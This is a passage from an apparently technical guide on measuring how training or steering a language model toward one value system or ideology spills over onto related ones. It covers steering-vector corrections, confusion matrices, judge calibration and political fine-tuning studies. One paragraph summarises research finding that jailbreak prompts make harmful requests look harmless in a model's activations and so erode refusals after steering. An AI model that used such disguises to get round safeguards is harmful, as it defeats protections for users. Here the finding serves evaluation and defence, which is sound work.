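| Model trained on neutral text | 3 | 3 points |
| Average of the other three models | (16 + 22 − 18) ÷ 3 | 6.7 points |
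| The same average without the libertarian model | (16 + 22) ÷ 2 | 19 points |

The last estimate is high because both of the remaining models moved left. A developer who subtracted it from the social-democratic model's 26 points would wrongly conclude that most of the spillover was drift, when much of it came from views that the left-wing ideologies share. The targets in the average should therefore come from many clusters, as they largely did in the study of 24 traits.

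A comparison with a matched neighbour model doesn't need this estimate, because drift that the two models share cancels out.

The model that writes the training examples can also cause unintended changes. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. Each copy tended to move toward the character of the model that wrote its examples. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. If one model wrote the social-democratic texts and another wrote the democratic-socialist ones, the two trained models might differ because of their writers, so the same model should write the examples for every row.

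### Whether filtering the questions hides spillover

Spillover also depends on the questions. If a question about power-seeking also lets a model show narcissism, one answer can raise both scores. Hunter and colleagues reduced this overlap in five stages, using pairs of model answers to each question, one high in the trait and one low.

1. They checked that each judge gave no score to clearly irrelevant answers.
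2. They scored every sample answer on all the other traits.
3. They removed a question if its high and low answers also differed by more than a set amount on two or more unintended traits.
4. A model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the version with the least overlap.
5. They generated new questions to bring each test back to its planned size.

Results are easier to interpret when each test question involves only one value. Otherwise, a high correlation between the scores for two values might only mean that their tests contained similar questions. But single-value questions may also make a change in one value look more isolated than it is in use, because people's real questions often involve several values at once.

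Suppose social-democratic training raises a model's social-democratic score by 30 points on all questions. It also raises the democratic-socialist score, by 10 points on questions that involve only one of the two ideologies and by 28 on questions that involve both. If 80% of users' questions involve both, the average democratic-socialist gain in use is 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 10, or 24.4 points. The gap between the social-democratic and democratic-socialist gains is then 5.6 points in use, compared with 20 on a test limited to questions that involve only one ideology.

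The actual filter is milder than this. It allows overlap with one unintended trait, so two close neighbours can still share many questions. But the training examples came from the same filtered sets as the test questions. Ordinary text usually expresses several traits together, so training on it might produce more spillover than a quarter of the target's gain. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that even their filtered examples never express one trait cleanly.

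Contrast items are also a selected set, so they raise the same issue. To find out how often the difference between two value systems will affect users, the developer needs a second set that resembles real use and includes the questions where the two systems overlap. Reporting the gap on each set prevents readers from taking the larger gap as a description of everyday behaviour.

### The net steering effect

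Pan and colleagues summarise spillover from steering vectors in a single number, the net steering effect. For each question, a judge compares the steered answer with an unsteered one and decides which puts more emphasis on a particular value, counting a tie as half. The measure is then

net steering effect = how often the steered answer wins on the target − how often it wins on the other values, on average

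A vector with no effect would win about 50% of the time on every value, for a net effect of zero. A vector that increased the model's emphasis on all values equally would get the same result.

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B toward each of the four values from their persona experiment as it answered 200 questions about climate change. They compared ordinary steering with a version that corrects for the similarity between the vectors.

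| Steering | Wins on the target | Wins on the other values | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

(The net effects come from unrounded figures.) The correction also helped in two larger models, though less. The net effect rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.5 to 7.2 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the improvement in the net effect in the main experiment came from a drop in wins on the other values, which fell by 6.5 points to well below 50%. Wins on the target rose by only 1.6 points. The corrected vectors therefore made the model emphasise the other values less than it did without steering. This drop improves the net effect, but someone who asked for more attention to social justice may not have wanted less attention to accuracy. Reporting the two percentages separately makes such side effects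 visible.

#### How the correction works

Steering vectors for different values often point in similar directions, so adding one also moves the model's activations along the others. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding the first moves the activations by 1 along its own direction and by 0.7 along the direction of the second.

Pan and colleagues put all these overlaps in a matrix *G*, with a 1 on the diagonal for each vector's overlap with itself. To find how much of each vector to add, they multiply the requested changes by the inverse of *G*. For two vectors with a similarity of 0.7, the inverse is

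*G*⁻¹ = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7²) × [1, −0.7; −0.7, 1] = [1.96, −1.37; −1.37, 1.96]

To change only the first value, the developer uses the first column, adding 1.96 times the first vector and subtracting 1.37 times the second. The total movement along the first direction is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37, which is 1. Along the second, it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37, which is 0.

The cancellation is exact for the activations at the layer where the developer adds the vectors. Later layers can mix the values again before the model produces an answer, so the developer has to measure the effect on the text.

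The correction also gets larger as the two vectors become more similar. At a similarity of 0.9, the developer would have to add 5.26 times the first vector and subtract 4.74 times the second. These two large pushes nearly cancel, leaving the small part that distinguishes the values. If that part carries little information about the value, amplifying it will not help. Xu and Sun ran into this problem when they kept only the specific part of their ethics vectors.

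#### What merging the values conceals

Pan and colleagues started with 12 candidate values and grouped them by their correlations and themes into the four used in the main experiment. Social justice, for instance, combined present-day equity, care, fair procedures and liberty. The group for future generations combined fairness to those generations with precaution, ecology and resilience. Because the most similar values were merged, the test didn't compare them with each other, and the rise from 5.9 to 14.0 points is little evidence of whether the correction can separate them.

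A later experiment partly answers this objection. When Pan and colleagues steered toward all 12 values separately, on 50 questions, the correction raised the net effect from 6.0 to 17.8 points. With eight values, the net effect rose from −3.5 to 9.0. Merging was therefore not necessary for an overall improvement.

But the net effect is still an average gap. The eight-value version tested each of the four values in the future-generations group separately, and the correction did not significantly improve the net effect for any of them.

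| Value | Ordinary steering | Corrected steering | Closest relatives tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −33.4 | −3.7 | It had none |
| Present-day equity | 6.0 | 36.0 | No |
| Ecology | −10.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Fairness to future generations | 2.6 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Precaution | 11.6 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Resilience | 3.7 | 1.4 | Yes |

The improvement was significant for only two values, accuracy and present-day equity, and neither is closely related to any of the other seven. Fifty questions may be too few to detect smaller improvements for the rest. Still, this pattern is expected from the geometry, since little of a vector remains after the correction removes everything it shares with several close neighbours.

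### How much a neighbour should move

The correction aims to prevent any movement along a neighbour's direction, but some movement is often appropriate. A social-democratic model whose score on the democratic-socialism test didn't rise would probably have missed a large part of social democracy. Pan and colleagues allow for related values by letting the user request both at once. In one such test, where the two vectors had a similarity of 0.87, ordinary steering worked better than the corrected version, with a net effect of 15.5 points compared with 3.5.

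To judge whether spillover is excessive, a developer needs to know how much to expect. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) used human data as their baseline in *The Illusion of Debiasing*. They instructed three models to answer a personality questionnaire as someone high or low in one of six traits, then divided the change in each other trait by the change in the target trait. They compared each ratio with how much the other trait typically differs between people who are one point apart on the target trait, estimated as a slope from 25,914 people.

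GPT-4o-mini's slopes differed from the human slopes by an average of 0.34 when it was instructed to be low in a trait and 0.69 when it was instructed to be high. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average differences were 0.30 and 0.37. Under the high instructions, even the pattern of which traits rose and which fell no longer resembled the human one in any of the three models. The correlations between these traits in people therefore do not fully explain the models' spillover.

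In the invented example, the developer could give both tests to committed social democrats. If they score 30 points above the untrained model on their own test and 24 points above it on the democratic-socialism test, the expected spillover is 24 points. The trained model's 26 points would then exceed the expected spillover by only 2, and even a perfect social democrat could achieve a nearest gap of at most 6 points.

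Ratios of this kind are unreliable when the target has barely moved. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, divide the average change in each of Schwartz's ten values by the size of the gain on the target. When they steered DeepSeek-V3.2 toward security with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, the gains were 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05. The same change of 0.02 in another value would therefore give ratios of 0.25, 1 and 0.4. The developer should report the gain next to any ratio, and leave out the ratio when the gain is close to zero.

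Chen and Shen also point out that an average can hide changes. A neighbour's score could rise by 20 points on half the questions and fall by 20 on the rest, leaving the average unchanged. They therefore calculate how strongly the changes in each pair of values correlate across scenarios. A developer can do the same with two columns of a matrix if both value systems are scored on the same questions.

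#### Properties that should stay the same

For some columns, the goal is no movement. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) call it control specificity when an intervention preserves properties closely related to its target. They measure it as the score on the related property after steering minus the score before.

The idea has been traced to earlier research on editing individual facts in a model, where an edit should leave other knowledge intact. One measure from that research, the neighbourhood score, checks whether the model still gives the right answers about similar subjects. For example, if an edit makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should still say that the Louvre is in Paris. Facts are simpler than values in this respect, because the correct answer about the Louvre doesn't depend on the edit.

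In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé tried to make models refuse fewer harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and designed or trained each method to keep the models refusing requests that really are harmful.

On ordinary harmful requests, the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by as much as 0.10 or rose by as much as 0.05, and most changes were not significant. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method reduced it from 0.55 to 0.25.

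Goyal and Daumé found that, in one model's activations, a jailbreak makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one. A vector that increases compliance with harmless requests then increases compliance with the disguised request too. A test of values could similarly miss a change if every question is neutrally worded. A social-democratic model might reject a state takeover of a bank when asked directly, but support it after a user has argued for it over several messages. The developer can check for this by repeating some contrast items after such an argument, with both the trained model and the matched neighbour model, and adding the results to the matrix as separate columns.

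## Identifying the value system from the answers, and checking the judge

A cross-evaluation matrix records a separate change in score for each value system. Another way to compare the trained models is to mix their answers, hide the labels and ask a judge which value system each answer was produced under. The judge may be a person, a language model given a description of each system, or a classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples. A confusion matrix then counts how often the judge assigns the answers from each value system to the correct system and how often to each of the others.

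### Reading a confusion matrix

In the invented example, each of the five trained models answers the same 100 questions, and a judge assigns one of the five ideologies to every answer.

| Model trained on | Labelled social democracy | Labelled democratic socialism | Labelled social liberalism | Labelled green politics | Labelled libertarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social democracy | 46 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
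| Democratic socialism | 30 | 46 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Social liberalism | 22 | 7 | 53 | 11 | 7 |
| Green politics | 12 | 14 | 10 | 63 | 1 |
| Libertarianism | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 90 |

Recall is the share of a system's answers that the judge identifies correctly. For social democracy, it is 46 out of 100. Precision is the share of answers labeled as a system's that are actually from that system. The judge used the social-democratic label 111 times and was right 46 times, so its precision for that label is 41%. The developer needs both figures, because a judge that labeled every answer social-democratic would have 100% recall for that ideology but 20% precision.

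With five equally common systems, guessing would produce a recall of 20%, which is the chance level. The judge's recall of 46% is more than twice that, but the errors suggest that little of the difference comes from recognising social democracy in particular. Of the 54 errors in the first row, 53 stayed within the left, compared with about 40 if the judge had spread its errors evenly over the four wrong labels. The judge nearly always recognised an answer as left-wing, but often chose the wrong left-wing system. It labelled 73 of the social-democratic answers either social-democratic or democratic-socialist, and was right about 46 of those, or 63%, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. The 63% is the counterpart of the nearest gap, and the developer should report it next to the overall recall.

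The chance level also assumes that the judge is not biased toward any label. Adding the untrained model's answers as another row tests this. If the judge labels 40 of those 100 answers social-democratic, the trained model's 46 is only a small increase.

A confusion matrix can reveal differences between models that changes in score miss. Two models that reach the same verdicts might gain equally on both ideologies' tests, but a judge who reads their reasons could still tell them apart. However, the matrix does not show how much training changed a model's views. A model whose views barely changed may still have picked up a habitual phrase that makes its answers easy to identify.

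### Seventeen simulated central bankers

In July 2026, Helm and Dassori's *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* simulated 17 of the 19 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Each persona was the same model, GPT-4o mini, with a biography of the member and a searchable collection of their public statements. For each question, the program gave the model the three statements closest in meaning to the question.

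All 17 personas answered 30 questions about monetary policy, such as whether a temporary rise in inflation is acceptable if it creates many jobs. Helm and Dassori converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, and trained a simple classifier to identify the persona from those numbers. They always tested the classifier on a question left out of its training.

Average recall was 48%, against a chance level of 1 in 17, or 5.9%, and the classifier beat chance for every member. Recall was highest for Jeffrey Schmid of Kansas City, at 93%, and lowest for the chair and the centrist governors, at about 30%. The classifier correctly identified about 28 of Schmid's 30 answers and nine of the chair's 30, while guessing would get about two right for each. The errors were spread across the committee rather than concentrated on one similar member, which Helm and Dassori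 attribute to language that the whole committee shares.

The classifier may have recognised opinions, turns of phrase or both. When the personas had only their biographies, average recall was 13% and five of the 17 fell below chance, so most of the identifying information came from the retrieved statements. Schmid had the smallest collection, with 83 statements against the chair's 9,855, and members with smaller collections were generally easier to identify. This may be because the chair and governors, who have the largest collections, usually agree closely with one another, as Helm and Dassori point out. It may also be because a search through 83 statements keeps returning the same few, so that the persona repeats their wording from answer to answer.

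There is separate evidence that the personas' opinions differed. Helm and Dassori used the answers to rank 16 members from dovish (more concerned about jobs) to hawkish (more concerned about inflation). The ranking agreed fairly well with the members' reputations in the news (rank correlation 0.63). Single questions about a member's priorities gave an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for questions about timing and tactics. Someone writing contrast items could therefore ask what a follower of each system values most rather than what they would do next.

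Helm and Dassori also tested whether a classifier could distinguish each persona's text from the real member's. The personas that were easiest to tell apart from their colleagues were no more lifelike than the rest. A model might likewise be easy to recognise as "the social-democratic one" and still represent social-democratic values poorly.

### Nine Austrian parties

Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, applied the method to real politicians. They trained a classifier to predict a speaker's party from speeches given in the Austrian parliament between 1996 and 2018. They put all of a member's speeches in either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising individuals. They then averaged its predictions over each speaker's speeches.

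The caption correctly puts the true parties in the rows of the study's confusion matrix, but the text puts them in the columns. The appendix lists 22 misclassified Social Democrats, 19 of them labelled as members of the conservative ÖVP, which matches the row for the Social Democrats (SPÖ). The table below regroups the matrix by the study's own rough placement of each party on the left or right.

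| True party | Speakers | Correct | Errors on the same side | Errors on the other side | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPÖ (centre left) | 207 | 185 | 2 | 20 | ÖVP (19) |
| ÖVP (centre right) | 222 | 211 | 5 | 6 | SPÖ (6) |
| FPÖ (right) | 175 | 157 | 16 | 2 | ÖVP (15) |
| Greens (centre left) | 44 | 37 | 6 | 1 | SPÖ (6) |
| LIF (centre right) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 | SPÖ (3) |
| BZÖ (right) | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0 | FPÖ (8) |
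| NEOS (centre right) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | FPÖ (3) |
| Stronach (right) | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | FPÖ (7) |
| Pilz (left) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | SPÖ (5) |
| All | 708 | 613 | 59 | 36 | |

Reading the axes the wrong way round swaps recall and precision. The classifier used the Stronach label only twice and was right both times, so its precision for that party is 100%. But it found only two of the 12 Stronach speakers, so its recall is 17%. Someone who misread the axes would conclude that it recognised all 12.

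The classifier named the right party for 87% of the speakers. Always answering "ÖVP" would have been right 31% of the time, which is a better baseline than 1 in 9 because the parties differ so much in size.

Of the 95 errors, 59 (62%) stayed on the same side of politics. About 41 would have if the classifier had spread its errors in proportion to how often it used each label overall. The errors therefore follow the clusters, though not overwhelmingly. Sulollari and colleagues observe that the classifier often mistakes a party for its predecessor. That is clearly true of the BZÖ, which former FPÖ members founded and which accounts for eight of the errors labelled FPÖ. It is less true of Pilz, whose members included several former Greens. The classifier labelled five of Pilz's six speakers as Social Democrats and one as a Green.

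In the largest group of errors, the classifier took 19 Social Democrats for conservatives. Their party governed with the ÖVP for much of the period, and eight of them had been ministers in those coalitions. Ministers have to defend the policies of the whole government, so the classifier may have responded to their role in government as much as to their beliefs. A developer could produce the same confusion by training one model on a governing party's speeches and another on an opposition party's.

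Three of the 95 errors were mistakes in the parliamentary records, which listed two FPÖ members under the ÖVP and a Social Democrat under the FPÖ. The classifier predicted the correct party in all three cases, so checking the labels behind the most surprising errors is worthwhile.

Averaging over speeches helped the large parties most. Combining each speaker's speeches raised recall for the Social Democrats to 89%, from 64% on individual speeches of reasonable length. For Stronach, recall rose only from 9% to 17%. Averaging removes errors that vary from one speech to the next, but not a consistent tendency to choose the larger parties, which had supplied most of the training data.

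### When the wording gives the label away

Sulollari and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier that only counted words. It tended to assign a Social Democrat's speech to a right-wing party if the speech mentioned immigration, even when the speaker was in favour of it. The main classifier seems to have made finer distinctions, at least in one pair of speeches by an SPÖ education minister. Both speeches supported all-day childcare, but the classifier labelled the one about parents' freedom of choice as ÖVP and the one about reducing inequality as SPÖ, so the reasons given for the policy may have made the difference.

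Names can also give away the answer, since a judge who sees the phrase "as a democratic socialist" can identify the value system from that phrase alone. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models scored lower at playing fictional characters when the characters' names were hidden, which suggests that earlier scores depended partly on what the models remembered about those names.

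Style is harder to remove. If the social-democratic training texts were long and formal and the democratic-socialist ones short and angry, a judge could separate the two models without understanding a word about ownership. Three checks help:

- Ask another model to restate every answer in plain language without names or slogans, and check a sample to make sure that the reasons survived.
- Train a classifier on length, punctuation and common words such as "the" and "but". If it does as well as the judge, the judge's success is no evidence of different values.
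- Repeat the identification with answers to questions that have nothing to do with politics, such as how to boil an egg. A judge that can still name the ideology is recognising the model's style.

#### The separability gap

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, measured style deliberately, in an October 2026 study of simulated customers. They wrote eight personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker, and had models play them in conversations with customer-service programs. They compared the customers' side of the conversations by the short sequences of letters it contained, a common method for identifying authors. For each persona, they calculated

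separability gap = average similarity among the persona's own conversations − average similarity between its conversations and those of the other personas

The table gives four of the results for Claude Opus 5, when the personas came with detailed instructions about style.

| Persona | Similarity within the persona | Similarity to other personas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious inquirer | 0.595 | 0.381 | 0.214 |
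| Vague storyteller | 0.469 | 0.363 | 0.106 |
| Frustrated complainer | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.027 |
| Busy multitasker | 0.193 | 0.238 | −0.045 |

A gap of zero or less means the persona's conversations resemble one another no more than they resemble everyone else's. In the three Gemini configurations, all eight personas had negative gaps.

Konnelly and colleagues summarise each model by the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. Chance is 50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 67%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 41%. The study's design may explain why a result fell below chance. Each persona went through a given scenario once, so two conversations by the same persona always came from different scenarios, while two by different personas sometimes came from the same one and shared its details. This would make different personas look more alike.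 The usual check, recalculating the result with shuffled persona labels, would not reveal the problem, because shuffling also puts conversations from the same scenario under one label. Comparing only conversations from different scenarios would avoid it.

Like the average gap between scores, this average can hide how similar two personas are. Konnelly and colleagues report that the vague storyteller and another persona, the social chatterbox, became almost interchangeable in most models. The storyteller's gap is still well above zero because the average includes six other personas that are less like it. To measure how well two similar personas are separated, the developer should calculate the gap for that pair alone.

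The same formula can measure values if the developer replaces similarity of wording with agreement on contrast items. If two social-democratic models from separate training runs agree on 80% of the items, and a social-democratic model and a democratic-socialist model agree on 72%, the gap is 8 points. When the answers are multiple-choice, differences in style can't have caused this gap.

### How well judges recognise similar roles

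All of this depends on a judge that can tell similar value systems apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can tell roles apart, using dialogue from novels, Chinese screenplays and a series of educational videos. The judge reads a remark by a known character and a reply by an unidentified one, then identifies who is replying. For the novels and screenplays, it chooses from four described roles, and the three wrong options are the roles whose descriptions are most similar to the right one. For the videos, it chooses among five levels of audience, from child to expert.

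The best of the 19 model versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 33.4%. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%. In October 2026, Konnelly and colleagues still cited these as the best reported results. The scores are a reason to test a judge, but they don't show how well a current model would do, because the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The comparison with people is also indirect. Each student answered 50 questions on which one model, DeepSeek-R1, had been confidently wrong, while the models answered all 28,565. Zhou and colleagues had reduced the full set to this size from more than 110,000 by removing short replies and any question on which another model, Qwen-max, gave more than 50% confidence to the right answer. Removing easy questions lowers the models' scores. The students' questions were probably even harder for models, though not necessarily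 for people.

The right answer was among Gemini's first two choices 92.6% of the time, so its main difficulty was choosing between those two. Neighbouring ideologies pose the same difficulty. The figure may overstate Gemini's ability, because some questions have fewer than four real options. In one published example, "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" are separate options, though they are the same character, who is also the known speaker.

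Zhou and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on style. In one test, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the model has to identify the character who replies. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% probability because the reply sounded careful and logical, and gave Ron, the correct answer, 10%. Models trained to reason at length generally did better. Showing the judge a few solved examples also helped, but combining several answers from the same judge made almost no difference. Two models that their developer had fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the original versions.

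Human judges are not always so accurate. In Du, Guo and colleagues' *TwinVoice* (2025), judges had to pick a particular person's real reply from four options, given that person's earlier posts, conversations or story. On a subset of these questions, a majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 60% of the time. *TwinVoice* also labels each question by whether it depends on opinions, memory, reasoning or one of three aspects of style. A values test could use similar labels to check whether the judge succeeds on the questions about opinions or only on those about style.

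A judge can give consistent verdicts and still miss changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven language-model judges with small edits to texts. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed. They were better at detecting when a claim had been extended to more cases than when it had been made firmer. That is a serious weakness when comparing similar value systems, which may differ mainly in how firm their claims are. For example, a social democrat might say that the state may take over a failing water company, while a democratic socialist might say that it must.

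Using several language models as judges does not solve this if they share biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared a panel of three language-model judges with 151 human raters. The panel's ratings of verbosity correlated with answer length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the panel's ratings correlated with the tested models' descriptions of themselves at 0.53, compared with only 0.18 for the human ratings. The second difference rests on one test with 25 models and could be partly chance. Still, a developer who checks a questionnaire only against a language-model judge could mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

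### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall result. Consider a judge that chooses between two labels, A for social democracy and B for democratic socialism. It labels true A answers as A 70% of the time, but it also labels true B answers as A 40% of the time. If *t* is the true share of A answers, the judge will report

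observed share of A = 0.70 × *t* + 0.40 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

true share of A = (observed share − 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40)

If the judge labels 61% of a model's answers as A, the estimated true share is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction from the same equation; Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Statisticians call the share of A answers correctly labelled A the judge's sensitivity (here 70%), and the share of B answers correctly labelled B its specificity (here 60%). This use of "specificity" is unrelated to the specificity of an intervention.

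Without the correction, a poor judge makes models look more alike than they are. If 70% of one model's answers and 30% of another's are truly social-democratic, this judge will label 61% and 49% that way, shrinking the difference from 40 points to 12.

The correction restores the difference, but it divides by 0.30, so any sampling error in the observed share becomes about 3.3 times as large. The next table shows the effect for three judges and 400 answers, 70% of which are truly A.

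| True A labelled A | True B labelled A | Observed share of A | Sampling error multiplied by | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 1.1 | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 40% | 61% | 3.3 | 8.1 points |
| 55% | 45% | 52% | 10 | 25 points |

These standard errors assume that the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, but the rates have to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled reliably. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes the uncertainty from this sample in its confidence intervals. With 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error for the middle judge rises from 8.1 to about 14 points, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 42% to 98%. Collecting more answers from the model would barely narrow this interval, so the developer needs more calibration answers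 or a better judge.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction working under better conditions. GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, so the correction multiplied the sampling error by only 1.2. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times. They acknowledge assuming that the judge made errors at the same rates across all 65,704 pairs.

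That assumption is riskier when the developer is comparing trained models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge treats them all alike. If the developer calibrates the judge on answers from a model that was only told to be a democratic socialist, those answers may be full of familiar slogans, and the judge may do much worse on a trained model's subtler answers. It is safer to have people label a sample of answers from each trained model. Even people who know both ideologies may disagree about some answers, in which case the calibration labels also contain errors.

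### Testing several values by several methods

The judge and the questions can also fail together. One way to check for this is Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod procedure, which involves measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. A developer could measure both ideologies with multiple-choice questions and with judged essays, across many models with varied training. The correlations might be as follows.

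| What the developer correlates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Social democracy by choices and by essays | 0.60 |
| Democratic socialism by choices and by essays | 0.55 |
| Social democracy by choices, democratic socialism by essays | 0.50 |
| Democratic socialism by choices, social democracy by essays | 0.45 |
| Both ideologies by choices | 0.75 |
| Both ideologies by essays | 0.70 |

The procedure applies three criteria to each trait:

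1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with a correlation significantly above zero. Both ideologies probably pass, with 0.60 and 0.55.
2. That correlation should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods. Both pass again, since these are 0.50 and 0.45.
3. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Both fail, because 0.75 and 0.70 are higher.

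The third criterion fails when the method influences the scores more than the difference between the traits does. For instance, some models may choose firm answers to every multiple-choice question, which raises the scores for both ideologies. But two ideologies that really do go together will also correlate highly under any method. A failure therefore shows that these tests do not separate the ideologies well, but not whether the tests or the ideologies are responsible. Each test should also give similar scores when repeated. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), describing the criteria for ergonomic assessments, says that these reliability figures should be the highest in the table.

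In November 2026, Zhang, Tan and colleagues applied the three criteria to personality traits in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters, each described in five ways. The researchers measured six traits by three methods: a questionnaire in which the persona described itself, multiple-choice decisions in everyday situations, and open answers that a language model scored. Six traits and three pairs of methods give 18 tests for each of the 20 combinations of model and description, or 360 in all.

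| Criterion | Tests that passed |
|---|---|
| The same trait agrees across methods | 99% |
| It agrees more than different traits do across methods | 79% |
| It agrees more than different traits do within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Nearly every test passed the first criterion, including almost a third that failed to separate the trait from others. With personas drawn from two collections of real chatbot conversations, 75% of the tests passed all three criteria for one collection and 63% for the other.

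Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while the other four traits passed only about half of theirs. Creative imagination did worst, meeting the second criterion 33% of the time and the third 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the influence of the methods. It may also matter that creative imagination and intellectual curiosity are the only two of the six in the same broader trait, open-mindedness. These two were again the hardest to tell apart in the two collections of chatbot conversations.

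The researchers also tried to identify each of the 75 personas by matching its behaviour to the questionnaires. They picked the right persona 15% of the time from its multiple-choice decisions and 10% of the time from its open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance. As with the central bankers, these rates are far above chance but much too low to identify an individual persona reliably.

All three methods drew on the same model, so a response style common to all three could have raised every correlation between them. Replacing the language-model judge with two others changed the correlations by only about 0.02 on average, but Contreras's results show why agreement among such judges is limited reassurance. A test of values could use human ratings of the essays as one of its methods. The developer would then see whether people, who do not share the judge's training, also find more social democracy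 in the essays of models that choose social-democratic answers.

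## Political parties and ideologies

Political tests of language models usually place a model on a scale from left to right. Many combinations of opinions produce the same score, so the score cannot show which party's views a model has learned. A social democrat who wants high taxes and strict limits on immigration could get the same score as a green who wants moderate taxes and open borders. A second axis for social issues would separate these two, but it might not separate a democratic socialist from a social democrat who wants unusually high taxes.

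A left–right score can also move toward a party while the model's answers become less like those of the party's supporters. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers with different political leanings, then compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. Their partisan score is a model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. A similarity of 1 means that the model's answers have the same distribution as the group's on every question.

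| Model | Similarity to Democrats | Similarity to Republicans | Partisan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.047 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | 0.072 |
| Trained on balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.034 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.008 |

The scores come from unrounded figures. Left-leaning training raised the partisan score only because the model's answers became less like those of Republicans. They also became slightly less like those of Democrats. That drop of 0.008 may be noise, but there is no sign that the model learned what Democrats think. The model trained on balanced economics was the most similar to Democrats, although its partisan score fell. Someone using only the last column to choose a model for simulating Democratic voters would choose the wrong one.

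### When a whole side moves together

Left–right scores can still show that a cluster moves as a whole. Graham and colleagues had a judge rate answers on ten subjects outside economics from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how scores on four of those subjects changed from the original model's.

| Subject | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
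| Criminal justice | −0.32 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The 95% intervals for all 12 changes exclude zero. The balanced model, which serves as a control, also moved right, so about a third of the right-trained model's shift on criminal justice would have appeared after training on economics answers that favoured neither side.

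The effect doesn't depend on the judge. When the models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions, the left-trained model chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-trained model 23%. The training even affected answers to questions about physical direction. When asked to choose between turning left and right, for instance, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. Choices between east and west, which have no political meaning, did not change.

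Fine-tuning had more effect than showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt. The left-leaning examples reproduced much of the shift on other subjects, but the right-leaning ones reproduced very little and moved the model slightly left on criminal justice. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of non-political text roughly halved the left-trained model's shift. With the same mix, the right-trained model still differed significantly from the original on only two of the ten subjects.

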